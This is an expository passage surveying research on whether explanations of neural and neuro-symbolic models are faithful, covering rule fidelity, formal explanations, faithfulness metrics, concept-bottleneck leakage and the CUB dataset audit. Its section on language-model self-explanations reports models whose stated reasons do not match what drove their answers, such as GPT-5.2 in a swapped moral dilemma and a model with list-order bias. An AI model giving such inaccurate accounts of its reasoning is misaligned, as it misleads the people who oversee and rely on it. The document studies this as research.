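Suppose a network makes yes-or-no decisions on 100 cases and gets 90 right. An analyst fits a set of rules, A, that agrees with the network on 95 cases. All five disagreements are on cases the network got wrong, and since there are only two possible answers, A gets those five right. A colleague fits another set, B, that also agrees with the network on 95 cases, but its five disagreements are all on cases the network got right.

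| | Rules A | Rules B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the network's 90 correct decisions | 90 | 85 |
| Agreement on the network's 10 errors | 5 | 10 |
| Fidelity | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy of the rules themselves | 95% | 85% |

Someone checking the network before it goes into use mostly wants to know where it goes wrong. For five of the network's ten errors, Rules A give the correct answer, so the checker has no hint that the network got it wrong. Rules B reproduce all ten errors, but also suggest five that the network doesn't make. A checker who chose between the two sets by accuracy would pick Rules A, which conceal more of the network's errors. The rules that Kodavanti and colleagues extracted for breast cancer may have this problem, since they were right much more often than the network on patients with extreme values.

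Analysts can avoid this by reporting fidelity separately for the network's errors. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, similarly recommend that tests in which an observer predicts a model's outputs include more of the model's errors than would occur naturally. If half of the test cases were errors, rules A would have a fidelity of only 75 per cent and rules B about 97 per cent. However, analysts need to know the correct answers to identify the errors, and people often extract rules from a network because they no longer have its training data.

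### What the layer's own record covers

A deciding layer's output can't differ from the system's decision, because it is the decision. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a small driving system with such a layer. From a dashboard camera image, a network assigns probabilities of 0.9 to a red light, 0.2 to a pedestrian and 0.1 to a green light. The layer's rule is to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the presence of a pedestrian is independent of the presence of a red light, the probability that the car should stop is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92. A trace, or record of the steps, would list the probabilities, the rule and the result, so anyone could redo the arithmetic.

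But the trace starts at the network's output of 0.9. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* points out that an explanation like this is faithful to the symbolic computation but doesn't explain how the network produced its symbols. The trace would be identical whether the network had responded to the traffic light or to the brake lights of the car in front. (Whether the network's "red light" matches what people mean by the words is a further question.) The paper suggests investigating the network separately, for example by identifying the circuits inside it that carry out particular steps.

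Even a partial trace requires the rules to be part of the running system. Some engineers use rules only during training, penalising the network when its outputs break them. The finished network's outputs may follow the rules most of the time, but the network contains no symbolic step to inspect.

### From the decision back to the pixels

Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, proposed a way to continue the explanation past the symbols and prove each part of it. They start from the abductive explanation, a set of features that forces the decision whatever values the other features take, and from which nobody can remove a feature without losing this guarantee. If the system κ gives decision c for a case v, a set X forces the decision when

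for every possible case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

The matching notion for "why not?" questions is a contrastive explanation, which *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines as a minimal set of features that, if changed, is enough to change the decision. The Savannah sparrow rule accepts a bird if it is striped and not warm-coloured. Both features are needed to guarantee acceptance, but changing either one gets the bird rejected. For a warm-coloured bird without stripes, either feature alone guarantees rejection, and both have to change before the rule accepts the bird.

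Paul and colleagues illustrate their method with two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101. A network reads each digit separately, and a rule then works out whether the first number is greater than the second. The answer is no, and the method explains it by working backwards. It first finds a minimal set of digits that forces the answer. The first number begins with 0, so it is at most 3, and the second begins with 1, so it is at least 4. Those two digits force the answer whatever the other four are. For the image of each of those two digits, the method then finds a minimal set of pixels that forces the network to read the digit as it did. Together these pixels make up a hierarchical explanation.

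Another of their tasks, based on the game Pac-Man, shows how to find a minimal set. The picture is a grid of 25 cells containing a player, a flag and eight ghosts. A network identifies what is in each cell, and a program computes the shortest path from the player to the flag that avoids the ghosts. To explain why the path takes at least five steps, one can remove the ghosts one at a time, recompute the path each time, and put a ghost back only if removing it makes the path shorter. The remaining ghosts, with the player and the flag, are the explanation. In the experiments, a logic solver handled this part, and a program for verifying neural networks handled the pixels.

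Paul and colleagues compared this with SHAP, a common method that uses Shapley values to estimate each pixel's contribution to an output. The table gives averages for the Pac-Man task, where each picture has 10,000 pixels.

| Method | Cells involved | Pixels in the explanation | Time | Guarantee for the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 18% | 1,617 | 8 minutes | Holds for any change to the other pixels |
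| Hierarchical, local | 18% | 1,033 | 10 minutes | Holds for small changes to the other pixels |
| Hierarchical, with SHAP for the pixels | 18% | 1,728 | 1 second | None |
| SHAP on the whole two-part system | 100% | 456 | 20 hours 45 minutes | None |
| SHAP on a single large network | 100% | 7,038 | 5 minutes | None |

SHAP produced the shortest explanation, but one of the least useful, when it treated the two-part system as a black box. It picked out only 456 pixels, scattered over all 25 cells, and Paul and colleagues concluded that the result made no sense. Finding the relevant cells first accounted for most of the improvement, and this step takes little computation because the program that computes the path is already symbolic.

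The proofs for the pixels are harder to scale. The network in the Pac-Man system had a single hidden layer of 128 units, and the purely neural alternatives were too large for the verification program to handle in reasonable time. The method also assumes that the network reads each cell independently, which would not be true of a network that uses the whole picture to interpret each part.

A proof doesn't single out one explanation either. In the binary example, the three zeros of 000 are another minimal set that forces the answer, since zero is not greater than any of the possible numbers. With images, the choice of pixels depends on the order in which the program tries to discard them. If it starts at the top left, it discards mostly upper pixels, and the explanation ends up at the bottom of the image. Paul and colleagues had the program discard dark pixels and those far from the centre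 first, partly because the results looked better. Each of these explanations is correct because its pixels are enough to force the network's answer, but none describes what the network does with them.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

For networks too large for proofs, researchers change the input and measure how the output responds. Let s(x) be the score a model gives to its answer for input x, such as a probability, and let R be the set of features that an explanation names as important. Two common measures are

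sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A low sufficiency value is good, despite the name, because it means the named features support the answer nearly as well as the full input. A high comprehensiveness value is also good, because it means the model's score falls when those features are removed.

Other explanations assign every feature a number for its importance. Infidelity tests whether these numbers predict what happens when the input changes:

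infidelity = average of (predicted change in score − actual change in score)²

Suppose a bird network gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of being a Savannah sparrow. The probability is 0.88 with the beak hidden, 0.87 with the chest hidden, and 0.01 with both hidden. Someone explains the decision by pointing to the chest. This explanation scores well on sufficiency, because hiding the beak and leaving the chest visible lowers the probability by only 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. It scores poorly on comprehensiveness, because the beak is also enough for the prediction, so hiding the chest lowers the probability by only 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03. The explanation is therefore faithful if it means that the chest was enough for the prediction, but not if it means that the chest was necessary.

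Importance numbers have the same problem. Shapley values divide the total drop of 0.89 into 0.45 for the chest and 0.44 for the beak. If the test hides one feature at a time, the drops are 0.03 and 0.02, so infidelity is about 0.18. An explanation that assigned 0.03 and 0.02 would have a perfect infidelity of zero, but a reader would probably conclude that the network hardly used either feature.

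Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that these three measures can contradict one another. They built a four-feature model that gives one input a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compared three explanations, taking the two features with the highest importance as the set R.

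| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The importance numbers 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly match the effect of removing each feature, so their infidelity is zero. But with only features 1 and 2 present, the model's score is just 1, so this explanation is the worst of the three on sufficiency. Better access to the model wouldn't settle the disagreement, because every score the measures use is already known.

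Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single requirement that isn't fully specified. A list of important features doesn't specify whether they were enough for the decision or necessary for it, so someone has to choose the meaning that suits the purpose. They expressed eight published measures in a common form and found that the measures differ in which altered inputs they test, what response they count in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. All eight depend only on how the model's score responds to altered inputs. A surrogate that matched a network on every possible input would therefore pass any test of this kind, even if it computed its answers in a completely different way.

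The choice of measure can affect people directly. When American lenders refuse credit, the law requires them to give the applicant the "principal reasons", which must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons by Shapley value. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to a risk score, though neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

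Ranking factors by what each would change alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which ranking lenders should use. A readable deciding layer would help because it could print "short history and heavy use together: 4 points" without dividing the points between them. But if the layer has many such lines and the notice has room for only a few, the lender still has to rank them.

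### Predicting a model from its own explanation

A language model can explain its decision in ordinary words without any readable layer. The same process produces both the answer and the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this process has no access to information about itself, so the explanation is unlikely to be real introspection.

One test of faithfulness is to change a single detail and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the model's judgement of Jordan, a faithful explanation of the new judgement should mention the secrecy. But language models can give different answers to the same question, and *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that even deleting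 a comma can change the output. So a change in the answer may have little to do with the meaning of the added word.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. A model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. Another language model, the predictor, sees the description and the decision, along with a second patient who differs in at most two features. It predicts the first model's decision for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

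(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, covering subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Using existing cases avoided the odd combinations, such as medically inconsistent patients, that can arise when researchers alter descriptions. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available at the start of 2026. They averaged the results over five predictors.

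Every model's explanations improved the predictors' overall accuracy. For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.18 to 81.44 per cent, a score of 35.6 per cent. Scores for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The smallest models scored lowest, but beyond a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage. The subject mattered more than size. The average score was 42.8 per cent on diabetes and 6 per cent on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse.

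Roughly 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

These scores don't show that a model can report how it reached its decision. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, the predictors still scored 28 to 33 per cent, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower than with the model's own explanations. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other model's explanations provided around nine tenths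 of the benefit, so most of the score must come from reasons that another model could supply given the question and the answer.

The score also depends on how predictable the model is without the explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model to act in line with its explanations. The training raised predictors' accuracy without the explanation from 73 to 78.5 per cent, so the explanation could add less and the score fell. A model can therefore score low because it is easy to predict, not because its explanations are bad.

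Mayne and colleagues tested yes-or-no decisions about short lists of features, in settings where the models had no obvious reason to mislead. Results on messier tasks are less encouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations, then edited the prompts and sampled new responses to find out what affected those behaviours. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five observers predict the effects of these edits. In a separate example, a model chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. The model chose it in all 30 responses when the show was listed first, but in only 4 of 30 when it was listed last.

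Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged self-knowledge and found none. They trained two models on the same data about the behaviour of one of them, and that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did. They suggest that their results differ from Mayne's results on explanations because classifying short lists of features is much more orderly than explaining mistakes in open conversation.

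The form of an explanation also affects how well an observer can predict the model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*) had models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then measured how accurately an observer predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. Reasoning written before the answer raised accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4. A plain template quoting the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, but the gain fell to about 2 when a language model rewrote the selected evidence as smoother prose. In the Qwen 3 models, however, Mayne and colleagues found that short final explanations helped predictors more than the much longer reasoning did.

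Nearly all of these observers were language models, which can do well without using the explanation. Poché and colleagues gave them a text-classification task in which the classifier was wrong on half the test cases, so an observer that always gave the correct class would match the classifier 50 per cent of the time. On several datasets, observers that saw only the class names, with no explanations or examples, matched it more than 70 per cent of the time. Subtracting the score that observers get without explanations, as Mayne and colleagues do, solves part of the problem. Replacing the class names with codes such as "Class 1" forces observers to use the explanations, but the best "explanation" in that version of the test only revealed which class each code stood for, and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

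## Shared meaning: whether people and the model use a concept in the same way

The class names helped those observers because they already knew what the words meant. Readers of a decision layer also bring their own meanings to words such as "striped" and "opacification". The layer misleads them if the network's values for those concepts measure something else, as the label "rust" did when the network applied it to wet concrete.

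### Interpretable to a particular person

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) argued in *GlanceNets* that a network's concepts are interpretable only if they support symbolic communication, in which the model and its user attach the same or nearly the same meaning to each symbol. They developed this argument in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), which treats interpretability as a relation between a machine and one specific person. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation, but a patient would find the word meaningless, so no list of concepts is interpretable in general.

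People's concepts also may not match the causes of what they see. Biological processes in the tree make an apple look ripe, but most people judge ripeness by redness and know nothing about those processes. They might not be able to understand a network even if it recovered the true causes perfectly.

To define shared meaning, Marconato and colleagues imagine giving the person a set of knobs, one for each of the person's own concepts, and a display of the network's values. Turning the "stripes" knob changes the stripes on the bird in the picture. If one value on the display then moves in a way the person can follow, the person can give that value the name "stripes". They call this name transfer, and their definition of alignment states when it will work:

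Mⱼ = μⱼ(Hᵢ, Nⱼ), where i = π(j)

Mⱼ is one of the network's values, and Hᵢ is the single human concept it stands for. The map π pairs values with concepts, μⱼ turns the concept into the value, and Nⱼ is random noise. The network's values are aligned with the person's concepts if there is no mixing and the relation is monotonic. No mixing means that if Hᵢ stays fixed, changing the other concepts doesn't change Mⱼ. Monotonic means that as Hᵢ increases, the average of Mⱼ either always increases or always decreases.

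Researchers who study representations already had a name for the absence of mixing, which is disentanglement, and they have often linked it to interpretability. Marconato and colleagues prove that it is exactly the no-mixing half of their definition. Three invented units, all of which respond to the stripes on a bird's chest, show why the other half matters:

| Stripes | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C, pale chest | Unit C, warm-coloured chest |
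|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Light | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Heavy | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Unit C mixes stripes with colour, so a value of 0.4 could mean light stripes on a pale chest or no stripes on a warm-coloured one. Units A and B ignore colour and are both disentangled. But someone turning the stripes knob would see Unit B drop from 0.7 to 0.1 and then climb to 0.4, and could not guess what a medium amount of striping would do. Only Unit A is aligned. (A unit that fell steadily as the stripes got heavier would pass too, because people can learn to read a reversed scale.)

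Some mixing of concepts is harmless. A person who thinks of an object's position as left-right and up-down could still follow a network that records it as a distance and an angle. A network that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would be much harder to follow. Marconato and colleagues extend their definition to allow mixing within groups of related concepts, but they leave the psychological question of which groups people can handle to user studies. The definition also covers concepts that affect each other. For example, anyone who knows that heating metal changes its colour would expect the network's value for colour to change when they change its value for temperature.

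Perfect alignment between people's concepts and the model's does not guarantee understanding, since a reader can still be inattentive or overloaded. It isn't strictly necessary either, because people talk successfully without agreeing on the exact meanings of their words. Similarly, a model that sorts apples by ripeness needs to share the meaning of "red" with its users, but not of "blue".

The practical difficulty is getting labels from the people who will read the explanations. Crowd workers, online sources and language models can all supply labels cheaply, but these may not match how a radiologist reading the explanation uses the concepts. Matching an unaligned network to one person's vocabulary could take up to 2ᵏ labelled examples for k yes/no concepts, or about a million for 20 concepts. If the network is already aligned, changing each of its concept variables once is enough to match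 them to that person's vocabulary.

### Leakage

A value can track its concept closely and still carry something else. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two forms of leakage using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true label for a concept, Ĉᵢ the network's representation of it, and Y the correct decision. Leakage between concepts occurs when

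I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

so that the network's value for one concept reveals more about another concept than the true label would. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

so that the value reveals more about the decision than the true label would.

The sparrow layer accepts a bird if 2 × striped − 1.5 × warm − 0.5 is above zero. Suppose that all the birds in one batch of photographs face away from the camera, so no striped chest is visible, and "warm" is 0 for all of them. Half are Savannah sparrows. The true label for "striped" is "no" for every bird, so it provides no information about the species. But suppose the network gives "striped" a value of 0.3 when it detects a yellow patch near the eye, which only the Savannah sparrows have, and 0.1 otherwise. The Savannah sparrows score 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the layer accepts them. The others score 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the layer rejects them.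 The value identifies the species perfectly, which is one bit of task leakage, even though the screen shows "not striped" for every bird.

*GlanceNets* describes an early experiment in which researchers trained a network to recognise two concepts, the handwritten digits 4 and 5. When they showed it the other digits, its values for "4" and "5" could be used to predict whether a digit was odd or even much better than guessing. Marconato and colleagues point out that better labels for 4 and 5 would not prevent this leakage of information, because the network could not detect that a 7 was unlike anything in its training. Their own model gives no answer in such cases. They later proved that if a person's concepts can vary independently, values aligned with those concepts cannot leak.

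However, the formulas compare the network with a label rather than with the meaning of the word. If the label for "striped" is only yes or no, a value that rises as the stripes get heavier may contain more information about the species than the label does. This counts as leakage even though the extra information is entirely about stripes.

### The case against leakage, and a defence

Critics of leakage say that it makes corrections unpredictable. If a birdwatcher sees no stripes on one of the Savannah sparrows and confirms "not striped" by setting the value to 0, the score falls from 0.1 to −0.5. The layer then rejects a bird it had identified correctly, although the birdwatcher only confirmed what was on the screen. Critics also say that readers can't reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, and that the hidden information may be a shortcut that fails elsewhere, for example in a region where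 other species also have yellow patches.

Espinosa Zarlenga's defence starts from the premise that real concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need. The input X therefore contains information about the decision Y that the listed concepts C lack, written I(Y; X | C) > 0. For instance, a list without "scales" makes it hard to identify reptiles. Automated methods for finding concepts don't solve this problem, since models built on their lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

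If the list of concepts is incomplete, a predictor that receives only pure concept values can't use the missing information, so it will make avoidable mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga cites studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability and concludes that a useful model needs some leakage.

The remaining premise is that leakage need not spoil corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the leaked part holds nearly all the relevant information that the concepts lack. The second, localisation, is that the information about each listed concept is in the component that a correction changes. In the sparrow model, this would mean moving the yellow patch out of "striped" and into a separate, unnamed value, which the birdwatcher's correction would not change.

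To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for any decision error that remains when every listed concept has its correct value. The conjectured reason this works is that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected value directly is simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere. In one experiment, an ordinary network trained with this penalty learned to respond to corrections on 22 of its internal units, though nothing else in its training tied those units to concepts.

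The main evidence comes from a test on the bird photographs that used only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model trained with the penalty and given 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, while a model without leakage identified 47.6 per cent. The two models detected the listed concepts about equally well, and corrections worked well in the leaky model. Without the penalty, a similarly large side channel had made corrections nearly useless.

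Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five most heavily weighted values for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 for two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts much as a non-leaky model does. It doesn't show how much the unnamed values contribute, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The gap of 26 percentage points in accuracy suggests that the unnamed values contribute a lot.

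Espinosa Zarlenga answers the complaint that readers can't reconstruct the model's reasoning by arguing that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. But if a model's predictions depend only on pure concept values, those values and their weights fully explain them, even when the predicted species is wrong. The leaky model gets the species right more often, but its list explains only part of its answer. Someone who wants help identifying birds may reasonably prefer the leaky model, while someone who has to justify refusing credit may not. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but sets them aside, arguing that all neural networks have them.

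### Correcting only some of the concepts

The penalty concerns cases where someone corrects every concept, but users with a list of 50 or 100 concepts will usually correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies these partial corrections.

They first proved that a model can come as close as one likes to meeting both conditions for benign leakage and still get much worse when someone corrects it. Their proof uses a listed concept C and an unlisted fact U, each equal to 0 or 1. The model has to predict a number such as C + 3U. Its leaked value Z is 0 if U equals the network's estimate of C, and 1 if they differ. The predictor therefore works out U by comparing Z with the concept value it receives. Suppose the truth is C = 1 and U = 0, so the right answer is 1, but the network wrongly estimates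 C as 0:

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Concept value | 0 | 1 |
| Leaked value Z | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor's conclusion about U | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction (right answer: 1) | 0 | 4 |
| Size of the error | 1 | 3 |

The user supplied correct information, but the predictor was using the network's mistake to decode the leaked value. The damage would be greater with a number larger than 3.

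This weakens the June paper less than it seems. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that benign leakage is necessary but not enough, because a model's response to corrections also depends on its predictor. The training penalty was meant to address the predictor, so the experiments with the penalty are a more serious test.

Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts, trained models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without the penalty, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average model's loss (a measure of error) by 0.0198. With the penalty, full correction lowered the loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the loss rose above its starting level at some point during the corrections. The problem grew as the lists left out more of the relevant information.

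They then added a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. This penalty reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4 per cent. The average worst rise fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, and the models stayed about 78 per cent accurate.

The percentages count any rise, and most of the rises were small. Real users would also choose which concepts to correct, probably starting with obvious mistakes, so random orders may exaggerate the problem. However, each loss is an average over many photographs, so a correction that helps on average can still lead to a wrong answer for the bird the user is looking at. These results do not refute Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that incomplete concept lists make some leakage necessary for accuracy. The claim that leakage need not spoil corrections now requires a second penalty, and even then about half the orders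 include a stage where corrections do harm.

Leakage may not be the only cause. If someone corrects one concept but leaves a closely related one wrong, the predictor receives a combination that may never have appeared in training. Verghese and colleagues note that this could happen even with a complete list of concepts.

### Where the accuracy on the bird photographs comes from

Much of this dispute rests on one dataset, CUB, the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined what CUB's concept labels mean.

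One online worker labelled each photograph. To reduce mistakes, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species and gave every photograph of that species the same labels. A photograph therefore has a label for leg colour even if a leaf hides the bird's legs. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-wide labels agreed with the workers' labels for individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time.

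A network that labelled only what each photograph shows should therefore match the species-wide labels about 82 per cent of the time. An ordinary bottleneck model matched about 95 per cent. Some of the mismatches behind the 82 per cent figure are workers' errors, but according to the audit, a model can score well above 82 per cent only by recognising the species and filling in its typical features. A model could score 100 per cent by doing only this.

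The audit then trained classifiers on the workers' labels, without the photographs. The best identified 37.5 per cent of the birds, while popular concept models identify more than 70 per cent. The labelled concepts alone therefore don't explain the models' accuracy. The 37.5 per cent is not a strict upper limit on the accuracy these concepts allow, because the labels contain errors and a photograph can show differences of degree that a yes/no label misses.

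Espinosa Zarlenga treats the full list of 112 concepts as complete, and Saralajew and colleagues treat it as incomplete. They disagree because they use different labels. The species-wide labels identify each species perfectly, since each has its own profile, but the labels for individual photographs do not.

To find the source of the additional accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues first checked whether the displayed concept scores were enough to reproduce a model's decisions. The scores were not enough for concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a long list of numbers but display a single score. With species-wide labels, these models were right 76.9 per cent of the time, but a classifier given only the displayed scores was right 69.7 per cent. With labels for individual photographs, the gap grew from 7 to 15 percentage points.

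They then restricted how much of the photograph could influence each concept score:

| What each image feature can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the scores were about as informative as the workers' labels. Most of the additional information therefore came from outside the patch, though the comparison is imperfect because the patch models differ from the full-image model in other ways and very small patches miss shapes and patterns. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species raised species accuracy to 55 per cent but lowered the scores' accuracy in identifying the features they were named after to 70.6 per cent.

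Small patches also showed which part of the bird produced each score. With species-wide labels, the strongest patch was near the correct part for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts. The model often scored body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the best guide to the species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59 per cent for the head and 46 per cent for the body, but only 8 per cent for the tail.

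Finally, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the model's identification of the species in 19.4 per cent of cases. A birdwatcher who checked the score for "wing" by looking at the wing would be looking at something that had little effect on the score. The audit didn't test corrections, but it undermines the assumption behind them that the person and the network are using the same evidence.

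### Random strings as concepts

A cruder test of shared meaning is to replace the concepts with nonsense or irrelevant terms. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a popular type of model, which computes concept values as weighted sums of image features and its decision as a weighted sum of those values. On a set of images from 100 everyday categories, these models still classified more than 85 per cent correctly when their concepts were random strings such as "hboxpfschan" or terms from Roman law.

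The reason is simple algebra. If z stands for the image features, W₁ for the weights that produce the concepts and W₂ for the weights that produce the decision, then

W₂(W₁z) = (W₂W₁)z = Wz

A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the model can work as if the concept layer weren't there. This type of model still passes the test for a deciding layer, because changing its concept values changes its decisions, but the test doesn't show whether the names of those values mean anything.

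Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the part that computes the concepts, which keeps the two steps from collapsing into one. Accuracy then depends on the choice of concepts. They also propose checking a list of concepts before training. A model that compares images with text scores how well each concept fits each image, and a good list should produce a few strong matches per image instead of many weak ones. This check would catch the Roman law terms but not a wing concept that the network predicts from the head.

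### A benchmark for concepts

Researchers have usually judged concept models by their accuracy on concepts and decisions, which would have missed most of these problems. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, assembled a broader set of tests. For models trained on labelled concepts, there are five:

| Property | How the benchmark measures it |
|---|---|
| Grounding | The share of the evidence for a concept that lies in the correct region of the image, plus the response to images in which one feature has been swapped for another |
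| Leakage | How much more a concept's value reveals about the decision than its true label does |
| Purity | How much better a true concept matches its best network value than its second best |
| Completeness | How quickly performance falls as the most useful concepts are removed, and recovers as they are restored |
| Coherence | How similar the regions behind a concept look from one image to another |

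The leakage score follows the definition of task leakage closely. For each concept it is

max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

where H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the decision, and the benchmark averages the result over all concepts. In the batch of sparrows facing away from the camera, the score for "striped" would be 1, the maximum. The score measures the amount of leakage and doesn't distinguish benign leakage from harmful leakage.

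Alshami and colleagues tested five kinds of supervised model on CUB and two collections of images with labelled parts. No model did best on everything, and grounding and coherence were consistently weak, even in models with high accuracy. Models whose concept values could fall between yes and no leaked more than models restricted to yes or no, but the yes/no models were harder to train and often less accurate.

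They also found that more accurate concepts can reduce leakage. This is compatible with the argument in *GlanceNets* that better labels for 4 and 5 would not help, because the two results concern different situations. On familiar kinds of images, a value that always equals its label can't reveal more than the label does. But even a perfect detector of 4s and 5s may respond to a 7, which the network has never seen, in a way that reveals information about that digit.

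For models that find their own concepts, there are no true labels to compare with, so the benchmark measures, for example, whether a concept responds to one kind of visual evidence or several. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, did comparatively well, but the benchmark relies on another neural network to judge which image regions look alike. None of these measures involves the particular person whose understanding is central to Marconato and colleagues' definition, so a model could do well on all of them and still use "opacification" differently from the radiologist reading its output.

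### Finding the missing concepts

Engineers can try to complete the list of concepts instead of allowing leakage, but they first need to know that one is missing. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for signs of a missing concept in the relations between the known ones.

In one thought experiment, a traveller believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. Moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. When the traveller dives into the ocean, they get closer to both at once, which makes no sense to them until they learn a third concept, depth.

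To detect this in a network, Parisini and colleagues compare two known concepts, r and l, with an unnamed feature j that a sparse autoencoder has found inside the network. Z and S are similarities, positive if two concepts push the network's prediction the same way and negative if they push it in opposite ways. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(Zᵣₗ) ≠ sign(Sᵣⱼ × Sₗⱼ)

The distances to the two poles are negatively related, so Z is negative. Depth is negatively related to both distances, so the product of the two S values is positive, the opposite sign to Z. The strength of the frustration is the absolute value of that product. For each pair of known concepts, the method finds the feature with the strongest frustration, then averages these strengths over all pairs to get a score between 0 and 1.

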